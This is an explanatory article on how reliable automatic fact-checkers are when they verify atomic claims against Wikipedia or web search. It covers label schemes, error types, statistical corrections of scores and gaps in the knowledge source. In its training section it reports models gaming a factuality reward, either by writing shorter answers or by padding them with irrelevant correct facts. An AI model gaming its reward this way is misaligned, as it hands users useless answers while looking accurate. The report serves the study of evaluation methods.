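# How reliable are automatic fact-checkers that verify single claims against Wikipedia or web search?

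## What a retrieval-backed verifier does and what counts as an error

A retrieval-backed verifier uses a language model instead of a human fact-checker to check short factual statements against written sources. Researchers built these systems because chatbots write long answers that mix right and wrong details. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of their sentences mixed details that Wikipedia supported with details that it did not. Paying people to check one biography cost about $4. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the automatic check costs about two cents.

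### From a sentence to a verdict

Take an invented sentence of the kind a model might write: "Ragna Vestli was a Norwegian cellist who joined the Bergen Philharmonic in 1958 and published a memoir." Before any checking starts, a language model splits the sentence into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information:

- Ragna Vestli was Norwegian.
- Ragna Vestli was a cellist.
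- Ragna Vestli joined the Bergen Philharmonic.
- Ragna Vestli joined the Bergen Philharmonic in 1958.
- Ragna Vestli published a memoir.

The two orchestra claims overlap in the same way as the worked examples in Min and colleagues' splitting prompt. If Vestli really joined in 1959, only one of the two claims is true.

Each claim then goes to the verifier on its own. The simplest search query is the claim itself. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sends the claim to Google and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. Other systems have a model write a more targeted query, such as "Vestli cellist Bergen Philharmonic joined". The verifier runs the query against its knowledge source, the body of text it may consult. The handful of passages or snippets that come back form the evidence packet. A judging model reads the packet alongside the claim and returns a verdict.

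Five claims give five verdicts. If the knowledge source supports four of the claims, the sentence has a factual precision of 4/5, or 80%. In symbols, for a text *y* with a set of atomic claims *A* and a knowledge source *C*:

factual precision(*y*) = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of claims in *A*)

To score a model, Min and colleagues average this over all the prompts the model answers, excluding those it declines. They acknowledge that the formula assumes nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but two of their annotators could still disagree about whether the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, given that he produced one music video. The measure also does not account for what a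 text leaves out, so a biography containing only one fact scores 100% if the source supports it.

FActScore, the 2023 verifier, checks claims against a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, split into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). For a claim from a biography, it uses only the subject's own article as evidence. A retriever, a program that ranks passages by how closely they match the claim, picks five passages from that article. The system then gives the judging model those passages, the claim and the words "True or False?". It reaches a verdict by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" or, if the model's owner does not expose those probabilities, by using the word the model writes.

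SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses live Google results instead of a frozen copy of Wikipedia. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, a model first rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and checks that it is relevant to the question. It then writes search queries, in five rounds by default, and reasons over the results to a verdict. Song and colleagues point out that the claims need rewriting because a search engine needs the person's name. A claim that begins with "he" does little harm in FActScore, which already has the right article. More recent designs leave more to the judging model, as in *OpenFC* (2026), where the model can either search the web or give its final label at each turn.

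### Three questions behind one verdict

A verdict of "supported" can mean that the claim is true, that the knowledge source supports it, or that the evidence given to the verifier supports it. People who discuss these systems easily confuse these meanings.

In the Vestli example, the orchestra's payroll could show that she did join in 1958, while her Wikipedia article mistakenly gives 1959. The five retrieved passages could be about her teaching and recordings and not include the date she joined. The claim would then be true, but Wikipedia would contradict it and the passages would neither support nor contradict it. A judging model that answers "not supported" would be correct about those passages, and its verdict would agree with Wikipedia by luck, but it would be misleading about Vestli's life.

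The same distinctions appear in real claims. Min and colleagues found a true claim about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books confirms but Wikipedia does not mention. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, Wikipedia supports the claim but the verifier's evidence does not. A model's biography of Lanny Flaherty correctly says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Wikipedia's page on the film confirms this, but FActScore takes its evidence from Flaherty's page, which does not mention Hackford.

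Min and colleagues chose the middle question deliberately. They argue that truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust, since sources conflict. Their human annotators could search all of Wikipedia and had to reject any claim they did not find there, regardless of what they knew. The automatic verifier receives only five passages from a single article. The same label therefore means slightly different things for the annotators and the verifier, and the "True or False?" in the prompt suggests a third meaning.

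Results vary considerably depending on whether the question is "does the source support the claim" or "is the claim true". Zhao and colleagues had three annotators check 786 biography claims using the whole internet. FActScore's verdicts agreed with the majority of the annotators only 70% of the time, mainly because the single page it relied on left out information. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) took biography claims that web search had supported and rechecked them against the subject's Wikipedia article, which supported only about two fifths of them. When the knowledge source is the live web, the first question comes close to the second, but the judging model still sees only a few snippets.

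### The labels, and what merging them hides

Most verifiers start from some version of three labels: supported, refuted, and not enough information. Song and colleagues define these labels by breaking the claim into parts, which in the Vestli example would be her joining the orchestra and the year 1958.

A claim counts as supported when each part is backed by at least one search result and no result contradicts any part. It counts as refuted (or "contradicted") when some result contradicts at least one part and no result backs that part. Otherwise it is inconclusive, either because no result bears on some part of the claim or because the results conflict over it. Under the prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025), claims with no clear referent, such as one about "Emily" or "a book", also count as inconclusive. *Veri-R1* (2025) and *ElementCheck* (2026) also use three categories, with slightly different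 names.

Unlike the other labels, "irrelevant" concerns the user's question rather than the evidence. In an example from Min and colleagues, a model lists a television programme among Ylona Garcia's appearances, but Wikipedia does not support the appearance. The separate claim that the programme is a TV show may well be correct, but the annotators mark it irrelevant because, without the appearance, it does not belong in her biography.

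SAFE filters out claims it judges irrelevant, while the human-labelled FActScore figures keep irrelevant claims in the denominator, where they count against the model. For PerplexityAI, a chatbot with built-in search, annotators marked 14.8% of the material irrelevant, and its published score was 71.5%. Excluding those claims raises the score to about 85%, calculated from the same published shares. But filtering can also remove relevant claims. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's relevance check on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

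Many systems then merge "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single label, "not supported" or "unsupported". FActScore does this, and so does VeriScore, the verifier of Song and colleagues. In the VeriScore data, human annotators labelled 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. After merging, 144 claims are labelled "unsupported", though the evidence contradicts only 9 of them.

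It seems that closer checking would not have settled most of the inconclusive claims. The researchers re-examined 15 of them. Two were too vague to check, and reading the full web page instead of its snippet confirmed one. Further searching on the remaining twelve weakly contradicted one and left eleven inconclusive. Amatya and colleagues point out that a true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one. A low score can mean that a model generated false claims, or that it wrote about subjects on which the search found little.

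There is still a fair case for merging, because a gap in the source is sometimes evidence. Min and colleagues describe a claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her, and if she had been in it, one of them very probably would. Of 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims they examined, 7 were of this kind. The inference only works if the source covers its subject thoroughly and the reader has read the whole page, since five passages or ten snippets cannot establish that something is missing.

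### False support and false rejection

With two labels left, a verifier can make two kinds of error. False support is a verdict of "supported" on a claim that the knowledge source does not support. False rejection is a verdict of "not supported" on a claim that the source does support. Both definitions take the knowledge source as the standard, so rejecting the true claim about Vestli and 1958 does not count as a verifier error, because the mistake is in Wikipedia.

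Min and colleagues report a case of false support, in which their verifier accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. They attribute the error to the judging model's tendency to guess nationality from a name. The Flaherty claim is a false rejection, because Wikipedia supports it on a page the verifier never opened.

False support raises the score of the model under test and false rejection lowers it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to be equally common. Amatya and colleagues had two people independently label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged, without showing them its verdicts. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A single accuracy figure would not show that its acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections.

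### What depends on the verdicts

Researchers use these verdicts to rank models. Min and colleagues scored 6,500 biographies written by twelve language models and by people, which would have cost about $26,000 to do by hand. Rankings can remain correct despite a fair amount of error if the verifier treats every model alike, which is not guaranteed. When Amatya and colleagues switched the evidence from web search to Wikipedia, two training methods went from ranking below the untrained model to ranking above it.

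Companies also use verdicts to report hallucination rates, the share of a model's claims that are wrong. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used its o3 model to list the claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web up to three times per claim, and judged whether each was true, with "unsure" as a separate verdict from "false". The company's chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, shows a rate of roughly 1% or less for gpt-5-thinking on each of three sets of questions. When so few claims are false, even a very good verifier's mistakes can add as much to the reported rate as the false claims do. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are false and the verifier catches them all, but it also wrongly rejects 1% of the correct claims. The reported rate would be about 2%, twice the real one.

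Training is probably the use with the most at stake. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore's verdicts as a reward to train a model, after cutting the verifier's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. They found that a model rewarded only for factual precision learns to write shorter, less detailed answers, because an answer with one correct fact scores as well as an answer with fifty. When they also rewarded detail, the model could score well by adding irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. The verifier may have judged every claim correctly, but the answer was still useless, so the researchers added a term to the reward for the answer's overall quality and relevance.

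Wrong verdicts are also a problem because training will tend to reinforce any kind of claim that the verifier regularly accepts by mistake. The effect of a single mistake depends on how the reward is built. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares a continuous reward based on VeriScore with an all-or-nothing reward that penalises any factual inconsistency the check finds. One wrong verdict among thirty shifts the continuous reward slightly, but a single false alarm can make a correct answer lose the entire all-or-nothing reward.

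## Why a small average error can hide many wrong verdicts

Min and colleagues report that FActScore has "less than a 2% error rate". This is an aggregate error, the gap in percentage points between a model's score from the verifier and its score from human annotators, rather than the share of verdicts that are wrong. A verifier that wrongly accepts 60 claims and wrongly rejects 60 others has an aggregate error of zero despite its 120 wrong verdicts, because the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections offset each other.

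### FActScore's accuracy, measured two ways

Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT (an older OpenAI model), ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators put the factual precision of the three systems at 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%. The researchers then ran seven versions of the verifier on the same biographies and recommended two of the versions to users.

One of the two verifiers uses ChatGPT to judge each claim against the retrieved passages. The other uses a much smaller open model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, along with a likelihood check, and accepts a claim only when both accept it. The likelihood check hides each word or part of a word in the claim in turn, and a separate model uses Wikipedia text to estimate how probable the hidden piece is. The claim passes if the average probability is above a threshold. This check catches the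 false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian.

To measure individual verdicts, the researchers also calculated an F1 score for finding unsupported claims. Let *h* be the share of rejected claims that really are unsupported, and *t* the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects. Then:

F1 = 2*ht* / (*h* + *t*)

F1 reaches 100% only if the verifier rejects every unsupported claim and nothing else. The table shows aggregate error in percentage points (lower is better), then F1 (higher is better).

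| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA with retrieval | 14.1 / 78.7 | 17.1 / 61.9 | 0.1 / 51.1 |
| LLaMA with retrieval and likelihood check | 1.4 / 83.2 | 0.4 / 70.5 | 9.9 / 53.3 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 5.1 / 87.5 | 6.8 / 80.2 | 0.8 / 65.8 |
| Random verdicts | 7.5 / 52.2 | 8.3 / 45.0 | 21.5 / 25.7 |

No verifier's error stays under two points on all three systems. LLaMA with the likelihood check is within two points on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but it gives PerplexityAI 61.6% when the human score is 71.5%. The ChatGPT verifier is close on PerplexityAI, but its scores for the other two are too high. The "less than 2%" figure depends on using different verifiers for different systems, and Min and colleagues used the human scores to choose the best one for each. Someone scoring a new model has no human score to guide that choice. If they had to use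 one of the seven versions for every system, the safest would be ChatGPT with retrieval, whose worst error is 6.8 points. In a small trial outside biographies, on ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers, the error was 7.4 points.

On text from InstructGPT and ChatGPT, the recommended ChatGPT verifier has a higher F1 than the other recommended verifier, LLaMA with the likelihood check, but a larger average error. It judges individual claims better, but most of its mistakes mark unsupported claims as supported, which inflates the average score. LLaMA with the likelihood check makes more mistakes, but it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects claims in roughly equal numbers, so they largely cancel out in the average.

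The most striking case is in the PerplexityAI column, where LLaMA with retrieval alone comes within 0.1 points of the human score. Yet its F1 is 51.1%, which means it makes nearly two wrong verdicts for every unsupported claim it catches. Adding the likelihood check slightly improved its individual verdicts but raised the aggregate error from 0.1 to 9.9 points. Even random verdicts can look accurate by this measure. They give every system a score of about 50%, which is closer to ChatGPT's human score than the 75.4% from LLaMA with retrieval.

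More recent checks of individual verdicts also find far more than 2% disagreement. In *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, a verifier based on Wikipedia matched human verdicts 76.8% of the time. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore data. OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%. The students agreed with each other on 73.0%, so the model is not the only source of disagreement. In *JointCQ* (2025), the model Qwen3-14B did better, matching human labels on 91.4% of 93 claims. That test was easier because the annotators worked from the same search results as the model, and the figure leaves out claims they found unverifiable.

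### Why mistakes cancel for one model and not another

Whether the mistakes cancel depends on the verifier and also on how accurate the text is. Three quantities are enough to show this:

- *p* is the true factual precision, the share of claims that the knowledge source supports.
- *s*, the sensitivity, is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts.
- *t*, the specificity, is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects, as in the F1 formula.

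The verifier accepts a share *s* of the supported claims, and it also accepts a share 1 − *t* of the unsupported ones by mistake. The precision it reports, *q*, is the sum of the two:

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)

Subtracting *p* gives the aggregate error:

*q* − *p* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) − *p*(1 − *s*)

The first term on the right is false support as a share of all claims, and the second is false rejection. They balance at one level of precision, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive for model judges in general:

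*p* = (1 − *t*) / (2 − *s* − *t*)

The verifier overrates any model below that level and underrates any model above it.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 85% of unsupported ones, so *s* = 0.90 and *t* = 0.85. Its balance point is 0.15/0.25, or 60%. The table shows how it would judge 1,000 claims from each of four models.

| True precision | False rejections | False support | Wrong verdicts | Reported precision | Rejected claims | Of those, really unsupported |
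|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 105 | 135 | 37.5% | 625 | 595 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60.0% | 400 | 340 |
| 90% | 90 | 15 | 105 | 82.5% | 175 | 85 |
| 98% | 98 | 3 | 101 | 88.5% | 115 | 17 |

When 60% of the claims are true, the verifier's reported score is correct even though 120 of its verdicts are wrong. When 90% are true, it makes only 105 mistakes, but nearly all of them are false rejections, so the reported score is 7.5 points too low. More than half of the 175 claims it rejects in that case are true and need no correction.

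Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore's acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections, which fits this pattern. When most claims are supported, even a low rate of false rejection causes many supported claims to be rejected.

F1 also depends on the mix of claims. For the verifier in the table, it drops from 85% to 62% between the 60% and 90% models, even though *s* and *t* stay the same. PerplexityAI has fewer unsupported claims to find, which probably explains part of the fall in F1 there. F1 is therefore useful for comparing verifiers on the same text, but much less useful for comparing one verifier's performance on different texts.

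### Open models keep the ranking and shrink the gaps

The formula also predicts what happens to the difference between two models. If *s* and *t* are the same for both, then:

reported difference = (*s* + *t* − 1) × true difference

The multiplier for the verifier above is 0.75, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 15. The ranking stays the same as long as the multiplier is positive.

In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) provide data to test this. They rebuilt FActScore to run on freely downloadable models and had four of them judge the claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled. The table gives the score each model produced.

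| Judging model | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap, InstructGPT to PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |

All four keep the three systems in the right order, and all four shrink the distance between them. Gemma and Llama 3.1 come out best, with errors that total 12.2 and 13.4 points over the three systems, against 27.8 for Qwen and 55.6 for Olmo. Qwen is a good warning against testing a verifier on only one system. It is the most accurate of the four on InstructGPT, 0.3 points from the human score, and 18.9 points too low on PerplexityAI. (The paper's own discussion has the direction of some errors backwards. It describes Llama 3.1 as overestimating PerplexityAI, when 62.5 is well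 below 71.5.)

Lage and Ostermann then scored ten language models on a larger set of biographies without human labels, using Olmo to split the text into claims and Gemma to judge them. They compared the results with scores from Min and colleagues' two recommended verifiers. ChatGPT's biographies scored 71.6% with the ChatGPT verifier, 60.4% with LLaMA and the likelihood check, and 46.5% with Olmo and Gemma. Although these estimates of ChatGPT's accuracy differ widely, the ten models' scores from Olmo and Gemma had a correlation of over 0.99 with those from each of the other two verifiers.

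There is no contradiction, because correlation ignores the level and spread of the scores. If one verifier gave every model half the score another verifier gave, the correlation would still be 1. Min and colleagues advise users to run both recommended verifiers on a new model and report how well the results correlate. This is a reasonable way to check a ranking, but it can't show whether a model is right 70% or 50% of the time. A high correlation is also easier to get when the models are very different, and these ranged from 17.3% to 73.1% on the ChatGPT verifier. The ranking is less reliable among models with similar scores. GPT-4 is ahead of ChatGPT on the ChatGPT verifier and the open models, but slightly behind it on LLaMA with the likelihood check.

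### More accurate models are harder to measure

Min and colleagues tested FActScore on systems with scores between 42% and 72%. In that range, wrongly supported claims and wrongly rejected claims have a fair chance of cancelling out. OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking suggest that current models can be well above that range.

A verifier with a balance point of 60% would measure such models poorly. In the worked example, raising precision from 90% to 98% cuts the share of unsupported claims by four fifths, from 10% to 2%. The rate reported by the verifier would fall by only about a third, from 17.5% to 11.5%. Most of the remaining 11.5% would be the verifier's false rejections, which the model's developers cannot reduce by making the model more accurate.

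A very low reported hallucination rate rules out frequent false rejection. If a verifier rejects only 1% of all claims, it cannot have wrongly rejected more than 1% of them. But it could still accept a large share of the false claims. Suppose a verifier never rejects a correct claim and catches one false claim in three. It would report a 1% hallucination rate for a model whose real rate was 3%. To find the missed errors, someone would have to check many accepted claims by hand, since only about 2% of them would be false.

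Scores for whole answers are even less reliable. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 1% of correct claims, each independently. An answer with 30 correct claims then has a 26% chance of being marked as containing an error. Longer answers are more likely to be wrongly marked, which matters when a new model writes more than the old one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results per claim and per response, for conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Individual claims from GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those from GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. That may well be the main reason, but a grader that wrongly rejected correct claims would push the numbers in the same direction. The card does not give the grader's error rates in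 this test, so readers cannot separate the two effects.

### Correcting the score with a small human-labelled sample

If *s* and *t* are known, it is easy to undo the distortion. Solving the formula for *p* gives:

corrected precision = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

For the model with a reported precision of 82.5%, this is (0.825 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.90, the true value. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It corrects only the overall estimate. The same 175 claims remain rejected, 90 of them wrongly, so the method doesn't help anyone who wants to correct the text or train a model on the verdicts.

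Researchers must estimate *s* and *t* by having people label some claims that the verifier has also judged. Lee and colleagues calculate how uncertainty in these estimates affects the corrected score. In one of their examples, with *s* = 0.9, *t* = 0.7 and a reported score of 30%, it takes about 200 labelled items to get a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. They also show that choosing which items to label can help. When the verifier accepts most claims, it is better to spend the labelling budget on supported claims, because the corrected score then depends mostly on *s*.

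*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with a simpler one, prediction-powered inference, which does not need *s* or *t*. People label a random sample of the claims, and the researcher estimates the verifier's aggregate error by subtracting the human score on that sample from the verifier's score on it. The researcher then subtracts this estimate from the verifier's score on the full set. If the verifier accepts 165 claims in a sample of 200 and the annotators accept 180, the verifier's score on the sample is 7.5 points too low, and a full-set score of 82.5% becomes 90%. A tuned version gives the verifier's verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with the human labels.

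Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give the margin of error for each method in the worked example, assuming 200 randomly chosen human labels and a very large number of machine verdicts. For the model with 90% precision, the 95% margin of error is about ±5.7 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction, ±4.4 with prediction-powered inference and ±3.4 with its tuned version. Using only the 200 human labels gives ±4.2, a smaller margin than two of the three corrections.

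The verifier is more useful for the model with 60% precision, where the margins are ±6.0, ±4.8 and ±4.5 points, compared with ±6.8 from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a corrected model judge helps most when the true score is near 50%. They estimated *s* and *t* for seven judging models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to beat a purely human evaluation with the same number of labels, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

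All these margins assume that mistakes on different claims are independent. Claims from one biography often share the same evidence, so a verifier that has the wrong passage may get several of them wrong. Labelling 200 claims from ten biographies would therefore give much less information than labelling 200 from 200 biographies.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen correction works on a new model only if the verifier has the same *s* and *t* there as on the labelled sample, though the level of precision can differ. Lee and colleagues show in a simulation that the correction stays accurate when the labelled sample and the test set contain different shares of correct items, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. In the worked example, labels from the 60% model would show no aggregate error, so prediction-powered inference would leave the 90% model's score at 82.5%.

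A change in *s* or *t* is more serious. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of supported claims about famous people but only 85% of those about obscure people, because there is less to retrieve about them. If the true precision for obscure people were 90%, the verifier would report 78%. A correction based on the rates for famous people would raise this to 84%, still six points too low, and the usual confidence interval would not account for the difference in acceptance rates.

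Min and colleagues' published FActScore results suggest that *s* and *t* vary between systems. If they were fixed, the reported gap between two systems would always be the same fraction of the true gap, and never larger than it. The true gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT is 15.8 points, and the ChatGPT verifier gives 17.5. The true gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI is 13.2 points, and the same verifier gives 7.2. LLaMA with the likelihood check gives 17.6 and 2.9 points for these two gaps. The human and automatic scores come from the same biographies, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large change in the fraction. No single pair of values for *s* and *t* would correct the scores of all three systems.

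Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong. Two judging models marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject exam for language models. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same *s* and *t* increased the error. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, so the result was statistically significant but in the wrong direction.

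The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as *s* + *t* − 1, the multiplier that shrinks the gaps between models. It was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this number, so a small value greatly magnifies any mismatch between the two models. If it is zero, the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right and the formula has no solution. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a constrained maximum-likelihood method as an alternative, but it likewise requires the judge to accept correct items more often than incorrect ones.

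Marking exam answers is a different task from checking claims against retrieved passages, and a verifier with a multiplier of 0.75 would be far less erratic. But the shared correction caused errors even in mathematics, where Fiedler's judges did better and their quality did not differ clearly between the two models. It turned a near-tie into a false lead for Qwen of 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge.

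Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from every model in a comparison and publishing *s*, *t* and their uncertainty for each. With separate labels, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead in biology with both judges, though it exaggerated the lead to about 14 points. However, labelling answers from every model removes much of the saving from using an automatic verifier. A corrected score above 100% is a warning sign that needs no further labels. A verifier with *s* = 0.90 and *t* = 0.85 should never report more than 90% in the long run, so a reported 98% would be corrected to 111%, which would indicate that the old values of *s* and *t* do not apply.

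All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators either agree or have a set procedure for settling disagreements. If the annotators missed evidence that the verifier found, the correction will count the verifier's right answers as errors and move the score away from the true precision.

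## A fixed copy of Wikipedia as the knowledge source

FActScore's knowledge source is English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 April 2023, so neither a verifier nor an annotator can find evidence missing from that copy.

People edit Wikipedia constantly, so a verifier that used the live site could score the same biography differently in March and in May. With a frozen copy, any change in the score has to come from the model or the verifier. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) uses a copy dated 1 November 2024 for this reason. The copy that Min and colleagues used dates from around the time their annotators finished, so the verifier checks claims against roughly the same text as the annotators did. A fixed copy also settles what "supported" means, since anyone who doubts a verdict can check the same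 page.

The drawback of a fixed copy is that its gaps and mistakes affect every score. Human labels cannot correct for this if the annotators also work from Wikipedia.

### What Wikipedia leaves out

Min and colleagues worried that FActScore might penalise models for making true claims about obscure people when Wikipedia omits those claims. They took a random sample of 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about people they classed as rare or very rare, those with fewer than 1,000 mentions in Wikipedia and fewer than 1,000 views of their page. They searched the web for each claim and found support for three, including the one about Hibo Wardere's memoir. They concluded that Wikipedia contains most of the important information available elsewhere.

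Three out of 30 is 10%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 27%. A sample of 30 would contain three or more such claims only about one time in forty if the true share were 2%, and three or fewer about as rarely if it were 27%.

ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer. For the rarest people, Wikipedia therefore didn't support 84% of the claims. If a tenth of those were true, the real share of true claims would be about 24%, with 18% and 38% at the two ends of the interval. So the sample is large enough to rule out that most of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about obscure people were true, but too small to show whether gaps in Wikipedia lowered the score by 2 points or 22. The web also has gaps, so some of the 27 claims that failed the search may be true as well.

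A simple formula shows how much weight a missing fact deserves. Let *c* be the share of true claims of a certain kind that the source contains, and assume that the source contains no false ones. Then:

odds that an unsupported claim is true = odds that any such claim is true × (1 − *c*)

Film roles, as in the Julia Faye example, have a high *c*. Min and colleagues treated a missing mention the same way for the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated money to charities, but the inference is much weaker there. Suppose each claim starts with an even chance of being true. If Wikipedia records 95% of film roles, a claimed role that is missing from Wikipedia has about a 5% chance of being real. If it records 30% of charitable gifts, a claimed gift that is missing has a 41% chance of being real.

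Obscure people usually have short Wikipedia pages, so *c* is low for most claims about them. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, which could search the web, still scored only half as high for the rarest people as for the best known. Some of that drop may come from correct statements that the chatbot found on other websites but that were missing from Wikipedia.

The formula also shows that the 10% figure would not hold for a more accurate model. Suppose ChatGPT makes 1,000 claims about obscure people, and Wikipedia supports 200 of them. If 10% of the other 800 are true, there are 280 true claims, and Wikipedia contains 71% of them. Now suppose a newer model makes 1,000 claims about the same people and 950 are true. With the same coverage, Wikipedia would support about 679 of the true claims. Of the 321 unsupported claims, 271 (84%) would be true. The newer model would score 68%, and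 even a model that made no mistakes would score only 71%. Real coverage would depend on which facts the newer model included, but Amatya and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of web-supported claims, which suggests that such large gaps are realistic.

These tests also leave out the people Wikipedia covers worst. Min and colleagues selected only people who had a Wikipedia page, and a verifier that takes its evidence from the subject's page cannot check claims about anyone without one.

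### Facts on other pages and people with the same name

As the Lanny Flaherty example showed, FActScore misses facts that Wikipedia records outside the subject's own page. Min and colleagues' human annotators also got each of the following two facts wrong at least once. The page on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's own page does not mention the job. A table on the England cricket team's page shows that Jack Leach bats left-handed.

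Letting the verifier use every page gives it more irrelevant passages to sort through and creates a problem with people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley written by the open model Llama-2-13b-chat. According to the biography, Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each claim in the biography matches one of the two pages, so its FActScore is 100% by definition. But a reader would wrongly believe that a swimmer named Dick Hanley died at about 34.

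A verifier that read only the swimmer's page would reject the date of death. But someone has to choose that page first, and a request for a biography of "Dick Hanley" doesn't specify which man is meant.

Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, checks claims in groups:

1. A model sorts the claims into groups, putting two claims together if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same person.
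2. For each group, the system looks for the person whose Wikipedia page supports the largest share of the claims. Checking all of Wikipedia would take too long, so it considers only people who appear in the top five retrieved passages.
3. It checks every claim in the group against that one person's page.

All the claims about Dick Hanley would go into one group. If the swimmer's page supported more of them than the other Hanley's page, the claim about a death in 1970 would count as an error. A text that clearly described two Hanleys would produce two groups, each checked against its own page, and would not be penalized.

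To test the method, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people in Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models five passages retrieved from Wikipedia for each name and asked for a biography. Three freelancers with fact-checking experience then scored 100 biographies from each of three models, once by FActScore's definition, which accepts support from any page, and once by D-FActScore's. The freelancers also counted how many people each biography appeared to describe and how many it actually drew on.

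| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies nearly always seemed to be about one person, but they contained facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama scored 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which is enough for a high FActScore, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart.

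The automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models correctly but detected only part of the problem. For Llama, the two automatic scores were 8.9 points apart, compared with 16.4 points for the annotators' scores.

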